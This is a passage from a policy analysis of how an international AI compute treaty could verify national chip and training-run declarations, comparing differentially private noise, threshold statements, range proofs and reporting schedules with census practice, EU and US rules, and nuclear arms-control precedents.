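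The noise also gives the state an excuse for underreporting. Suppose inspectors find photographs and invoices showing that it had 2,600,000 chips on the reporting date. If it had declared 2,450,000 as an exact count, it would have lied, but with noise it can say that its records were correct and the random draw was low. The excuse becomes less believable after many low declarations, since 16 honest draws would all fall below zero only about once in 65,000 cases. But other governments would need to know the true totals to notice the pattern.

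Letting the other side draw the noise does not work either, because a rival that supplied State A's random numbers could subtract the noise from State A's answer and recover the true value. *Trust but Verify* (2021) describes the same problem when an authority asks for data from a transport company that may act strategically. The company could choose convenient random numbers if it supplied its own, but the authority could remove the noise if it supplied them.

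The two sides could generate the noise together. State A would pick a random number and hand it over in sealed form, the rival would announce a second number, and State A would combine the two to get its noise. Neither side could steer the result, and only State A would know it. State A would then have to prove that it used this noise. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) describes a method in which the publisher attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. The proof confirms that the publisher generated the noise honestly and added it to the right figure.

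The same work shows that such a scheme cannot be secure against opponents with unlimited computing power, because some part of it always depends on a mathematical problem staying hard to solve. This matters more to a government than to a company, since a rival can store a declaration and its proof for decades.

The proof also covers only the calculation, so it stops a state from misusing the random draw but doesn't show that the underlying total is true. If State A leaves a secret site out of its records before the calculation begins, it can still prove that it added the noise correctly. Inspectors would have to find the missing chips, just as they would with an exact declaration.

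A treaty body could avoid the cryptography by collecting exact totals and adding the noise itself, if states trusted it to keep those totals from spies.

Noise would also weaken the comparisons that inspectors rely on. If an exporter and an importer each add noise with a scale of 100,000 to their figures for the same shipment, the gap between the two has a standard deviation of 200,000 even when both are honest. The yearly chip balance has six terms, and noise of that size on each would give the balance a standard deviation of about 346,000 chips, nearly three times the error that a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP on a single run allows. If a treaty used noise, it would have to keep the other figures exact and show them only to inspectors.

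### The 2020 US census

The largest official use of differential privacy was the 2020 US census. Federal law requires the Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential, and officials feared that someone with a modern computer could identify people by combining census tables with voter lists and commercial data. In the three previous censuses, the bureau had swapped some household records between neighbouring areas. For 2020 it replaced swapping with an algorithm called TopDown.

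*Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023) describes TopDown as working in two steps. It first adds noise from a bell-shaped distribution to the counts for each area, which gives a slightly different guarantee from Laplace noise. It then adjusts the noisy counts so that they are non-negative whole numbers and the figures for small areas add up to those for larger ones. According to the Census Bureau, the 2023 release alone contained more than 7.5 billion statistics for over 7 million areas.

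The Census Bureau (2021) set ε at 19.61 for the data that states use to redraw voting districts, with 17.14 for the figures on people and 2.47 for those on housing. Test data published that April had used 12.2, but the bureau raised the value after users complained about errors in the counts for towns, tribal areas, and racial and ethnic groups. At ε = 12.2 the odds can change by a factor of about 200,000, and at ε = 19.61 by about 330 million. Steven Ruggles, a demographer who had criticised earlier versions for inaccuracy, said that the inventors of the method would consider such a high value "pointless", according to the Daily Herald's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool*. His criticism of the formal guarantee is fair, but ε is an upper limit on what anyone could learn, so a high value doesn't prove that outsiders can identify people.

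Critics also objected that the noise made the data less accurate. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) found that the bureau's decision not to prioritise accuracy for the smallest areas let errors add up in many cases. It also credited the method with being open about how the noise is generated, which lets outsiders allow for it in some analyses, whereas the rules for swapping were secret.

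Kenny and colleagues later ran the first independent test of both methods on data from the 2010 census. TopDown was about as accurate as swapping. The errors from either method were generally no larger than other census errors, such as missed people, but they could be large relative to the population of small places. TopDown's raw noisy counts were too inaccurate to use directly, but its second step removed much of the error.

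A treaty could not copy this repair. TopDown makes millions of related counts consistent with each other and with some exact totals, whereas State A would declare a single number. The bureau also protected information about individuals while publishing each U.S. state's population without noise, but a government with a sensitive chip count would want to hide the total.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2024) compared millions of computer-generated maps of state legislative districts using the official 2010 census figures and a version with the new noise. It found that legal thresholds can amplify the effect of the noise, because a small error can move a district across a line. But it found no support, at least for state legislatures, for Alabama's claim that the method prevented states from drawing fair districts. A treaty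 cap is also a sharp threshold. With a noise scale of 100,000 chips, an honest state 50,000 chips below its cap would declare a figure above the cap 30% of the time.

Alabama sued to stop the Census Bureau from adding noise to its 2020 figures, but Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), an NPR report, says the case was eventually dropped and states drew their maps with the noisy data. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) prohibited noise in all statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It made rounding, grouping and ranges the preferred protection and allowed the agencies to withhold figures only as a last resort. A department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate" use of noise had undermined confidence in the figures. The Census Bureau's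 *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the order applies only to new products, so the 2020 figures stand, and that the bureau plans to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

Many data users think the ban will make public statistics worse. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026) argues that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding. John Abowd, who led the bureau's switch to differential privacy as its chief scientist, told NPR that coarser figures alone would drastically reduce detail. After the ban, the first results from the bureau's large yearly survey came out six weeks late, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*, and the next release had no date.

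Both arguments have some force for a treaty. The case for noise over rounding is strongest when there are many detailed tables about small groups, and a compute treaty built on national totals would have no such tables. The objection about confidence is more serious between rivals than between a government and its citizens, because each rival would be asking the other to trust a figure it had deliberately made inaccurate. The American order does not cover treaty declarations, but American negotiators would find it awkward to propose a method that their Commerce Department has rejected at home.

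### Proposals for compute

There seems to be no published proposal to add differentially private noise to national compute declarations. The closest work, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), recommends privacy-preserving methods more generally, for any compute rule that could expose personal, commercial or national security information. For example, it suggests checking the identity only of customers who buy large amounts of cloud computing directly, using information providers already have, such as chip-hours and chip types.

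Researchers developed "information barriers" for inspecting nuclear warheads. These devices measure a warhead in detail but show inspectors only enough to confirm that it complies with an agreement. For a cap on chips, the equivalent would be a device that counts the chips exactly but shows inspectors only whether the total is below or above the cap. This would avoid adding random error that could hide cheating.

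## Threshold statements compared with reported quantities

A device that counts chips exactly but displays only "above" or "below" would produce a threshold statement. A state can also make one by declaring that no training run on its territory exceeded 10^25 FLOP last quarter, or that it hosts no more than 2,500,000 H100-equivalents. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have used similar thresholds to decide which AI developers must report. In both places, developers that crossed the threshold also had to report figures, because a yes-or-no answer omits much of what a regulator needs to check it.

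### How much a yes-or-no answer discloses

A yes-or-no answer reaches its limit of one bit only if the rival thought both answers equally likely. The average disclosure falls as the rival becomes surer of the answer:

**average disclosure = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)**

Here p is the probability the rival assigned to "below" before the declaration. The result is 0.81 bits when p is 75%, 0.47 bits at 90%, and 0.08 bits at 99%.

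How much a rival learns from a threshold statement depends partly on the threshold's purpose. If the treaty bans runs above the threshold, honest states and cheats that want to stay hidden will all answer "below", so the answer reveals almost nothing about any state's strength. It still has some use, because an official has to sign it, and evidence of a banned run would also prove that the declaration was false. If the treaty only requires notice of runs above the threshold, the answer reveals more, because an honest state may be on either side. The first time State A reports a run above such a threshold, its rivals learn that it has the chips, money and engineers for a project of that size.

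Some rules require a report only when a developer crosses the threshold, so silence means the developer is below it. This saves paperwork but gives a cheat an easy excuse, since a missing notice could be late or due to an honest counting mistake. A treaty could instead require a signed statement every quarter, even from states with nothing to report. If everyone complies, these statements disclose no more than silence would.

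### Trends, warnings and cross-checks

Suppose the treaty caps each state at 2,500,000 H100-equivalents, and State A's stock grows by 15% a year from 2,000,000. The table compares a threshold statement with a total rounded to the nearest 100,000:

| Report | True total | Threshold statement | Rounded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000,000 | Below | 2,000,000 |
| After 6 months | 2,145,000 | Below | 2,100,000 |
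| After 12 months | 2,300,000 | Below | 2,300,000 |
| After 18 months | 2,466,000 | Below | 2,500,000 |
| After 21 months | 2,554,000 | Above | 2,600,000 |

State A crosses the cap after about 19 months. Governments that received rounded totals could predict this after a year, with about seven months left to negotiate. If they received only threshold statements, they would find out after the violation.

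With a threshold statement, inspectors also lose a way to check the declaration. In the example year, State A's production and trade figures imply a stock of 2,300,000, so inspectors would question a reported total of 2,200,000. If State A declared only that it was below the cap of 2,500,000, both figures would be consistent with the statement, and inspectors would have no discrepancy to question. Customs records or power readings could contradict it only if they put the stock above the cap.

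A threshold statement also hides how a developer counted its compute. A developer that used a favourable conversion between number formats to get under a limit of 10^24 FLOP could truthfully say "below". A declared figure of 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP would at least prompt an inspector to ask how the developer calculated it.

A chip count can sometimes confirm a statement about training. A country with only 1,000 H100-equivalents would need 116 days for a run of 10^25 FLOP, so it could not complete one within a quarter. A country of State A's size has too many chips for the total to confirm such a statement.

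### How several lines rebuild the quantity

A treaty may set one threshold for notification, another for inspections and a third for a ban. If the thresholds are 1,500,000, 2,000,000 and 2,500,000 chips, and State A says whether its total exceeds each one, its three answers place the total in one of four intervals. A rival that had considered all totals between 1,000,000 and 3,000,000 equally likely would learn 2 bits, the same as if State A had reported a range 500,000 chips wide. With nineteen evenly spaced thresholds, the intervals would be 100,000 chips wide.

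Statements about thresholds in different agreements can also be combined to estimate the size of a run. European rules, American rules and MIRI's draft have together used thresholds of 10^22, 10^23, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A state that reported whether its largest run exceeded each of these would reveal the run's size to within a factor of ten, unless the run was below the lowest threshold or above the highest.

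Moving a single threshold can also narrow down a state's quantity, since each answer about a threshold in the middle of the remaining range halves that range. A rival with influence over the treaty body could propose changes to get this information, although ordinary updates would also reveal some. Drafters could limit the damage by announcing changes well in advance and applying them only to future reporting dates. A change in a state's answer would still reveal something, just as a change in a reported range does.

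MIRI's draft allows frequent changes to its FLOP thresholds. The head of the treaty's technical body could change them immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council led by the United States and China approved it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. If the treaty body lowered its thresholds at that rate, the reporting threshold would fall from 10^22 to about 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP in three years. At State A's assumed speed, a single H100 could do that much computation in just over four days, so almost anyone with an AI chip might have to report. This is one reason the draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

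### Lines in European and American rules

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the law, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Developers can usually tell in advance because, according to the preamble reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, training on this scale takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute up front.

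The developer's notice must include an estimate of the compute used, according to the law firm Freshfields, and describe how the developer calculated it, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The Commission must publish a list of the models concerned while protecting trade secrets. Outsiders can therefore learn that a model is above the threshold, while the regulator also receives the estimate. A treaty body could divide information between governments and inspectors in the same way.

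The threshold applies to the cumulative compute used to train a model, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting the work into stages. FLOP are still a poor measure of risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but prefer it because developers can estimate it fairly easily and it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. The guidelines also use 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all, but a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech falls outside the rules because it can do little else.

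The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The threshold may change. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. As more models pass the threshold, knowing that a model is above it helps less in identifying who is at the frontier, so compute estimates become more informative by comparison.

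EU notices would be a poor basis for a treaty declaration. They cover companies that place models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based, and the Act exempts AI systems used only for military purposes. A member state could have a military training run above 10^25 FLOP on its territory without the Commission receiving a notice.

The United States briefly had higher thresholds. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. The order did not specify a number format, so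 10^20 could mean 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers or 50,000 working on 8-bit numbers.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so neither threshold applies now. Ansari sees the order as evidence that governments can run such a reporting system, but points out that nobody tested whether the reports were accurate or complete when companies had reason to deceive. Neither the EU nor the United States built an independent technical way to check the reported compute or find undisclosed runs. A treaty between rivals could not rely on self-reporting to the same extent.

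The table compares these rules with MIRI's draft, which no state has adopted:

| | EU AI Act | US order of 2023 | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 10^25 FLOP for one model | 10^26 FLOP for one model; 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster | 10^22 FLOP for a report; 10^24 FLOP for a ban |
| H100-equivalents needed to reach the FLOP line in 90 days | 1,290 | 12,900 | 1.3 for a report; 129 for the ban |
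| Who reports | Developer | Company that trains the model or has the cluster | State |
| What they report | Estimated compute and method | Training plans and safety test results; cluster's location and total speed | Estimated compute, code and data, in advance |
| Status | In force | Revoked in January 2025 | Proposal |

The EU's threshold would probably rise over time, while MIRI's would fall. Under the Act, the Commission must keep the threshold in step with the state of the art. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26, so that the extra duties apply only to the most advanced models. MIRI wants to stop models from reaching a fixed level of danger, which takes less compute as algorithms improve. A state subject to both thresholds would make two different statements about the same training runs, and the gap between the thresholds would widen each time either moved.

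MIRI's draft would also let its technical body authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. A state with an authorised run could not truthfully declare that no run had exceeded the threshold, so the statement would have to cover only unauthorised runs.

### Two nuclear precedents

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for numerical limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Seismometers could detect a test, but the size of the signal also depended on the local rock, so they agreed to exchange the exact yields of a few past tests for calibration. The exchange was to happen on ratification, which took 16 years. Before then, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, while many seismologists argued that the American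 method overestimated Soviet yields.

The treaty took effect in 1990 with a new protocol. Each side could send inspectors to the other's tests if the planned yield was above 35 kilotons, and could measure the yield directly if it was above 50. Detailed checks therefore started at less than a quarter of the limit, too low for an error in the planned yield to conceal a violation. A compute treaty could similarly require states to report figures well before they reached the cap.

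The Trilateral Initiative tried to verify a threshold without revealing the quantity. The United States, Russia and the IAEA started it in 1996 so that inspectors could confirm that plutonium from dismantled warheads did not return to weapons. The shape and exact mass of the plutonium parts were secret, and ordinary IAEA measurements would have revealed them. They developed equipment that measured the radiation from a closed container behind an information barrier. The equipment's display was to show only whether the plutonium was of weapons grade and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum.

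The owner of the plutonium needed to know that the equipment leaked no secrets, and the IAEA needed to know that the owner had not rigged its display. Engineers built and demonstrated prototypes, but the initiative ended in 2002 and the IAEA never used the equipment to monitor the two countries' stocks.

The Trilateral Initiative is a weaker precedent for a cap on chips than it first appears. Its reassuring result was "above the threshold", which a state could get only by putting real plutonium in front of the detector. Under a cap, a state would need to show that it is below the threshold, and hiding chips makes that easier. Equipment of this kind would work better for verifying a promise with a minimum, such as placing at least 1,500,000 chips in monitored sites or destroying at least 200,000.

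### Range proofs

Cryptographers can produce a threshold statement from a number that nobody else sees. The method is a range proof, and some cryptocurrencies use it to hide the amounts people pay while preventing them from creating money. For State A under a cap of 2,500,000, it would work roughly as follows:

1. State A publishes a commitment to its total of 2,000,000, which fixes the number without revealing it.
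2. It subtracts the total from the cap and writes the difference, 500,000, in binary, as a sum of some of the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.
3. It commits to each binary digit separately and proves that each is either 0 or 1, without revealing which.
4. The other parties combine the sealed digits and check that they match the sealed total. The mathematics of the commitments lets them do this without opening any of them.

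A state with 2,600,000 chips would have a difference of −100,000. A sum of positive numbers cannot be negative, so the state could not complete the proof.

The treaty has to specify the number of binary digits. With 22 digits, the difference can be as large as 4,194,303, so the proof works for every total from zero to the cap and reveals only that the total is in that range. If State A used only the 19 digits it needs, the difference could be at most 524,287. The proof would then also show that State A had at least 1,975,713 chips, which is the kind of information it wanted to hide.

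A range proof, like a proof of honestly drawn noise, covers only the number that goes into it. A state that left 600,000 of its 2,600,000 chips out of its records could commit to 2,000,000 and complete a valid proof. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into controlling monitored chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. A range proof can protect figures about monitored and new chips, because those chips are on record, but it can't help find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to be the first of the three tasks to become infeasible as the compute needed for a violation falls.

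A statement about training runs would also need a trustworthy count of operations, which chips could in principle supply. Ansari notes that H100s already contain counters for this, but they were designed for debugging, and the chip's control software can access them. Ansari cites estimates that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to get into enough chips. Until then, State A would be committing to its own records, and inspectors would have to check those by other means.

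### When each kind of report works better

The case for threshold statements is strongest when a state is far from the cap. A 5% disagreement about the speed of State A's chips would still leave it well below a cap of 2,500,000, so nobody would have to resolve it. If State A reported a quantity instead, the same disagreement would show up as an apparent discrepancy every quarter. A government that fears looking weak, as Britain's did between the wars, may also find threshold statements easier to accept, because a state with 200,000 chips would give the same answer as one with 2,000,000.

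Because of that protection, a rival told only "below 2,500,000" may plan for 2,499,999, even if State A has far fewer. A state that is weaker than others suspect has to choose between hiding its weakness and giving them less reason to arm.

Reporting quantities also makes lying harder than reporting threshold statements does, because a cheating state has to keep its false totals consistent with each other and with outside records, while a false threshold statement can just be repeated.

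A single threshold also gives developers who want to avoid the duties above 10^25 FLOP a reason to stop at 9.9 × 10^24, and yes-or-no reports would not show how many had done so. If most large runs ended just below the threshold, drafters would have grounds to lower it.

### Statements by default, quantities when needed

These weaknesses suggest using threshold statements while a state is far from the threshold and asking for quantities when it comes close or another party has reason to doubt its statements. Ansari's survey describes a proposal for cloud companies that works this way. Providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

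Suppose State A has to report its total once it passes 2,250,000 chips, 90% of the cap. At 15% growth a year, it would cross this warning line after about 10 months and reach the cap nine months later. Until it crossed the line, a rival that had estimated its total at between 1,000,000 and 3,000,000 chips would learn about 0.7 bits from its statements.

If State A reported crossing the warning line, it would reveal as much as it does by reporting a change of range. A rival that knew State A's growth rate could place the total between 2,250,000 and about 2,330,000. Rounding the total to the nearest 100,000 would leave a wider range, so State A would lose little by reporting the rounded total at that point, and the other parties could compare that figure with trade and power data.

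Deciding who can demand figures is harder. If any party could demand them at any time, a rival would use the right to collect information. If demands needed broad agreement, a powerful state could block them. MIRI's draft lets its council approve challenge inspections and requires consensus for the council's proactive decisions. On that wording, the United States or China could block a challenge against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Even so, no state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a public accusation can harm the accuser and might turn out to be wrong.

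Drafters could make some requests automatic, so that no government had to accuse another. For example, a state would owe its full figures if import and export records differed by more than 20,000 chips, or if anyone found a large cluster at an undeclared address. Drafters could also select states at random, which would imply no suspicion. If each state had a 10% chance of selection every quarter, it would have a 57% chance of having to report its figures at least once in two years. In either case, the state would need records made before the request that it could not alter afterward.

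The best combination depends on the treaty rule:

| Treaty rule | Regular report | When figures are due |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on single training runs | Statement that no run exceeded the cap | Chip-hours for a site under suspicion or chosen at random |
| Cap on national capacity | Statement that the total is below a warning line | Total once the state crosses the warning line |
| Notification of large runs | Statement that there were no unreported runs above the line | Expected FLOP for every run above the line |
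| Freeze on growth | Statement that the stock has not grown | Chips made, received, sent abroad and destroyed, for inspectors every year |
| Ban on undeclared clusters | Site list and a statement that it is complete | Chip count for a site under inspection |
| Agreed balance between states | Totals or narrow ranges | Every report |

Under a freeze, State A could send its additions and removals to inspectors alone and give other governments only the yes-or-no result.

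Threshold statements are hardest to use when a treaty sets a balance between states. If the treaty allowed State A at most 20% more chips than its rival, State A's limit would change whenever the rival bought or scrapped chips, and State A would need to know the rival's total to calculate it. The treaty could instead set a fixed cap for each state, but the two would then have to renegotiate whenever both wanted to grow beyond their caps.

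## How often states report, and how late

A declaration can help other governments stop a violation only if it reaches them, and they finish checking it, before the violation is complete. Any reporting schedule therefore has to meet this condition:

**reporting interval + reporting lag + checking time < time the violation needs**

The interval is the time between reporting dates. The lag is the time a state has to file its figures after each date. The checking time is how long inspectors take to confirm or disprove those figures. The detection delay is the sum of all three.

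Suppose a treaty requires quarterly reports, 91 days apart, and allows 30 days for filing and 30 for checking. If State A starts a forbidden training run the day after a reporting date, inspectors will not finish checking that period for 151 days, two months after a 90-day run would have ended. If the run started on a random day, the average delay would be about 106 days, but a government that plans to cheat can choose its starting day. Faster filing and checking would not solve the problem, because the 91 days between reports are already longer than the run.

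The table applies the same calculation to other schedules, each with 30 days for checking. The last column gives the number of chips that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP within the delay.

| Schedule | Interval (days) | Lag (days) | Detection delay (days) | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 365 | 90 | 485 | 2,400 |
| Every six months | 183 | 30 | 243 | 4,800 |
| Quarterly | 91 | 30 | 151 | 7,700 |
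| Monthly | 30 | 10 | 70 | 16,500 |
| Weekly | 7 | 7 | 44 | 26,300 |
| Notice within five days of an event | 0 | 5 | 35 | 33,100 |

More frequent reporting forces a cheating state to use more chips. With yearly reports, 2,400 chips would be enough, and a hidden site that size is probably too small for satellites to find. With monthly reports, the state would need 16,500 chips, and satellites would have a better chance of finding a site that large.

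The gains shrink as reports become more frequent. Moving from monthly to weekly reports would more than quadruple the paperwork and save 26 days. Most of the remaining delay would be checking time, and 30 days is optimistic for checking a disputed figure. The plutonium discrepancy at Tokai took years to resolve. States also limit how much checking they will accept. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

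No schedule of regular reports is fast enough for a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which 10,000 chips could reach in 28 hours.

### What late discovery can still achieve

Daley argues that discovering a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model gives inspectors information but no warning. He wants chips to attest to their use during training, backed by a quick challenge procedure and penalties that increase in steps. Wasil and colleagues similarly count detection as early only if it comes before a state gains a meaningful unauthorised advantage.

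This standard is stricter than some rules need. If State A exceeds a cap on chips and inspectors find out six months later, the state can still export or destroy the excess. But a government can copy a finished model within hours, and nobody could confirm that it had deleted every copy. Late discovery of a training run can still deter cheating, since a state that cheats loses the benefits of the treaty, but it cannot undo the violation. Baker adds that weak verification gives states a reason to cheat first, in case their rivals are about to.

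If the purpose is to stop a run, drafters also have to allow time for a response. With monthly reports, inspectors would finish checking on day 70 of a 90-day run, leaving other governments 20 days to agree on what to do.

### When the cheat has to build first

A government without a suitable data centre has to build one before it can start a large run, which gives inspectors more time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took around four months. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale site, enough for roughly a million H100-equivalents, would take 12 months.

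Suppose the treaty requires states to declare sites under construction, and State A secretly starts building the day after a quarterly reporting date. Inspectors finish checking on day 151. If State A takes 12 months to build, they finish about seven months before the site opens. If it takes four months, the site has already been running for a month, and a 90-day run that began when it opened is a third complete.

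Inspectors would do much worse if the treaty covered only installed chips. In the four-month case, State A would have nothing to declare until about day 120. It would first have to include the chips in its report for day 182, and inspectors would finish checking that report on day 242, a month after the run had ended. Drafters can avoid this by requiring states to report from the start of construction.

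Finke instead uses the building times to set the notice a state must give before leaving a treaty. If a country outside the treaty started building a data centre for a run at the treaty's limit, the members would need to be able to leave and resume their own development in time to stay ahead. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice, and warns that building times could fall, especially if the treaty restricts smaller sites. Under this rule, a state that reported yearly could withdraw without filing another report. With quarterly reports, at least one reporting date would fall within the notice period.

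### The IAEA's timeliness goals

Nuclear inspectors also base their deadlines on how quickly a state could commit a violation. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary estimates "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. It also gives a goal for how soon inspectors should detect that enough material for a bomb is missing.

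| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The estimates assume that the state has already built its workshops, practised with substitute materials and made the other parts of the bomb. They exclude the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. Even so, the goal for plutonium metal is about three weeks longer than the conversion time, so the IAEA does not fully meet the timing condition for the most dangerous material. According to the glossary, detection time should correspond only approximately to conversion time.

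Chips also differ in how quickly a state could use them to complete a violation. If State A's code and data were ready, 100,000 chips in one cluster could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. If the chips were still in a warehouse and took two months to install, State A would need about 72 days. If it also had no building for them, it would need at least four months. Inspectors could therefore visit large working clusters most often and warehouses less often.

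The IAEA can relax its goals for a state once it has concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A compute treaty could move from monthly to quarterly reports after several years without problems. Concluding that a state has no undeclared chips would be harder, because perhaps a million of the world's leading chips have no known owner. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary describes a more flexible system, in which inspectors plan how often to check each state based on its nuclear industry, its cooperation and their past experience there.

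### What frequent reports disclose

Suppose State A's stock grows from 2,000,000 to 2,300,000 H100-equivalents in a year, but most of the new chips arrive in one large delivery. Its quarterly totals are 2,010,000, 2,020,000, 2,270,000 and 2,300,000. A yearly report would give only the last total, which would fit steady purchases of 25,000 chips a month equally well. A rival reading the quarterly reports would learn that State A acquired 250,000 chips in the third quarter. It could then search satellite images for a new building, find out which supplier had an unusually good quarter, and prepare for a large training run soon afterwards.

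Rounding to the nearest 100,000 would not hide the delivery, because State A would report 2,000,000 for two quarters and then 2,300,000 for two. A rival that had imposed export controls could also take the quarters with little change as evidence that the controls had worked until the summer.

Regular figures on use reveal even more. A project that occupied 100,000 chips for 30 days would use 72 million chip-hours, which is 5% of State A's capacity for the month but 0.4% of its capacity for the year. A rival might see the project start and stop in monthly totals, but a yearly total would hide it among ordinary changes in demand.

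Quarterly reports disclose more information than a yearly one. Suppose a rival thinks State A could add anything from zero to 400,000 chips in a quarter, and State A reports to the nearest 10,000. Each quarterly report then discloses about 5.3 bits, or about 21 bits over a year, while a single yearly report would disclose at most 7.3 bits. Frequent reporting also makes any random noise added to the figures less effective, because a rival can average it out.

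A yes-or-no statement reveals almost nothing when the answer is expected, even if a state repeats it every week, so drafters can require such statements often and figures much less often.

### What a lag protects

A reporting delay makes a figure less useful to a rival because a state's stock of compute keeps changing. Epoch AI's data suggest that the world's stock of AI compute grew about 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, a state would have 8% more compute than a 30-day-old figure showed, 27% more than a 90-day-old figure showed and nearly seven times as much as a two-year-old figure showed.

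However, a rival that knew the growth rate could correct for it, so the protection depends on how uncertain the rival is about growth. For a state that declares exactly 2,000,000 H100-equivalents, the table gives the range in which a rival would place the current total as the declared figure gets older.

| Age of the figure | Rival expects growth of 1.5 to 3.5 times a year | Rival expects growth of 10% to 20% a year |
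|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.07–2.22 million | 2.02–2.03 million |
| 90 days | 2.21–2.72 million | 2.05–2.09 million |
| 1 year | 3.0–7.0 million | 2.2–2.4 million |
| 2 years | 4.5–24.5 million | 2.4–2.9 million |

For the fast-growing state, a one-year lag leaves a range of 4 million, eight times as wide as the range left by a current figure rounded to the nearest 500,000. State A grows by only 15% a year, so even a two-year lag would hide little more than that rounding does. Using the same lag for every country would therefore give less protection to countries whose growth has slowed than to those expanding quickly, though the slower ones are the most likely to fear looking weak.

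Some information stays useful for years, whatever the growth rate. Chips last for years, so an old total is a fairly good minimum for the current one. Data centres stay where they are, so an old list of sites is almost as useful as a new one to someone choosing targets. A two-year-old figure could also help a rival work out how many chips smugglers brought in that year and which routes to close now.

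If inspectors also have to wait, a longer lag delays detection by the same number of days. A treaty could avoid this by giving the figures to inspectors promptly and to other governments later. START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, is a partial precedent. An annex in the State Department's online archive lists the treaty's six-monthly data under "Information Releasable After Three Months". The delay seems to have applied to publication, since the two governments exchanged the data directly. Under a compute treaty, State A could send its total to inspectors within 30 days, and they could pass it to other governments a year later. Until then, State A would depend on the inspectors to keep the figure secret.

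### Regular reports and prompt notices under New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Each side had 45 days to hand over a full set of data on its missiles, launchers, bombers and bases. After that, it had to update all of it every six months, within 30 days of the end of each period.

Between updates, each side had five days to notify the other of most events that changed the data, such as building a new silo. The notice had to include the number and type of the items, their location, the date and any serial number. Changes in warhead numbers were exempt. With 30 days for checking, updates every six months would alone have meant a detection delay of 243 days. The notices cut the delay to 35 days for the events they covered.

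The treaty also required a government that destroyed a missile silo to leave it visible to satellites for 60 days so the other side could check it. Inspectors could visit during the first 30 days. A compute treaty could similarly require states to keep scrapped chips for, for example, 30 days after reporting them destroyed, so that inspectors could examine a sample before the chips went to a recycler.

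A treaty that required notices of chip deliveries would need to set a minimum delivery size. State A acquires 400,000 chips a year, so a minimum of 1,000 chips per delivery would mean up to 400 notices a year, and a minimum of 10,000 would mean up to 40. Smaller deliveries would wait for the next regular report. A rival would also learn from each notice when and where the chips had arrived, unless the notices went only to inspectors.

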